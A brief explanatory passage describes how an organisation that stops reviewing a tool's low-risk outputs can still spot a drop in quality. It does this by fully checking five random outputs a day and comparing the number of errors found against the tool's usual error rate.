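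An organisation that stops checking low-risk outputs still needs to know if the aid gets worse. Its reviewers could fully check five random outputs a day, which would take 15 minutes and cover about 100 outputs a month. They would find about two errors a month at the aid's usual error rate of 2%, and about nine if an update raised the rate to 10%.
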